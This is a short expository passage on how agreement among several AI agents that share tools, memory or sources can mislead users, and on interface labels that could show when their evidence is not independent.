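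Telling users that the models are not independent seems the obvious remedy for misleading agreement. In their shorter paper, Lee and Lee propose labels that show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and a notice when several agents repeat the same evidence. Such labels might have helped in the used-car experiment, where both partial verdicts came from the same model.

Psychological research suggests that a general warning may not work. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count. A more specific display might work better. If three agents cite the same web page, the interface could show one source with three agents beside it instead of three separate confirmations.
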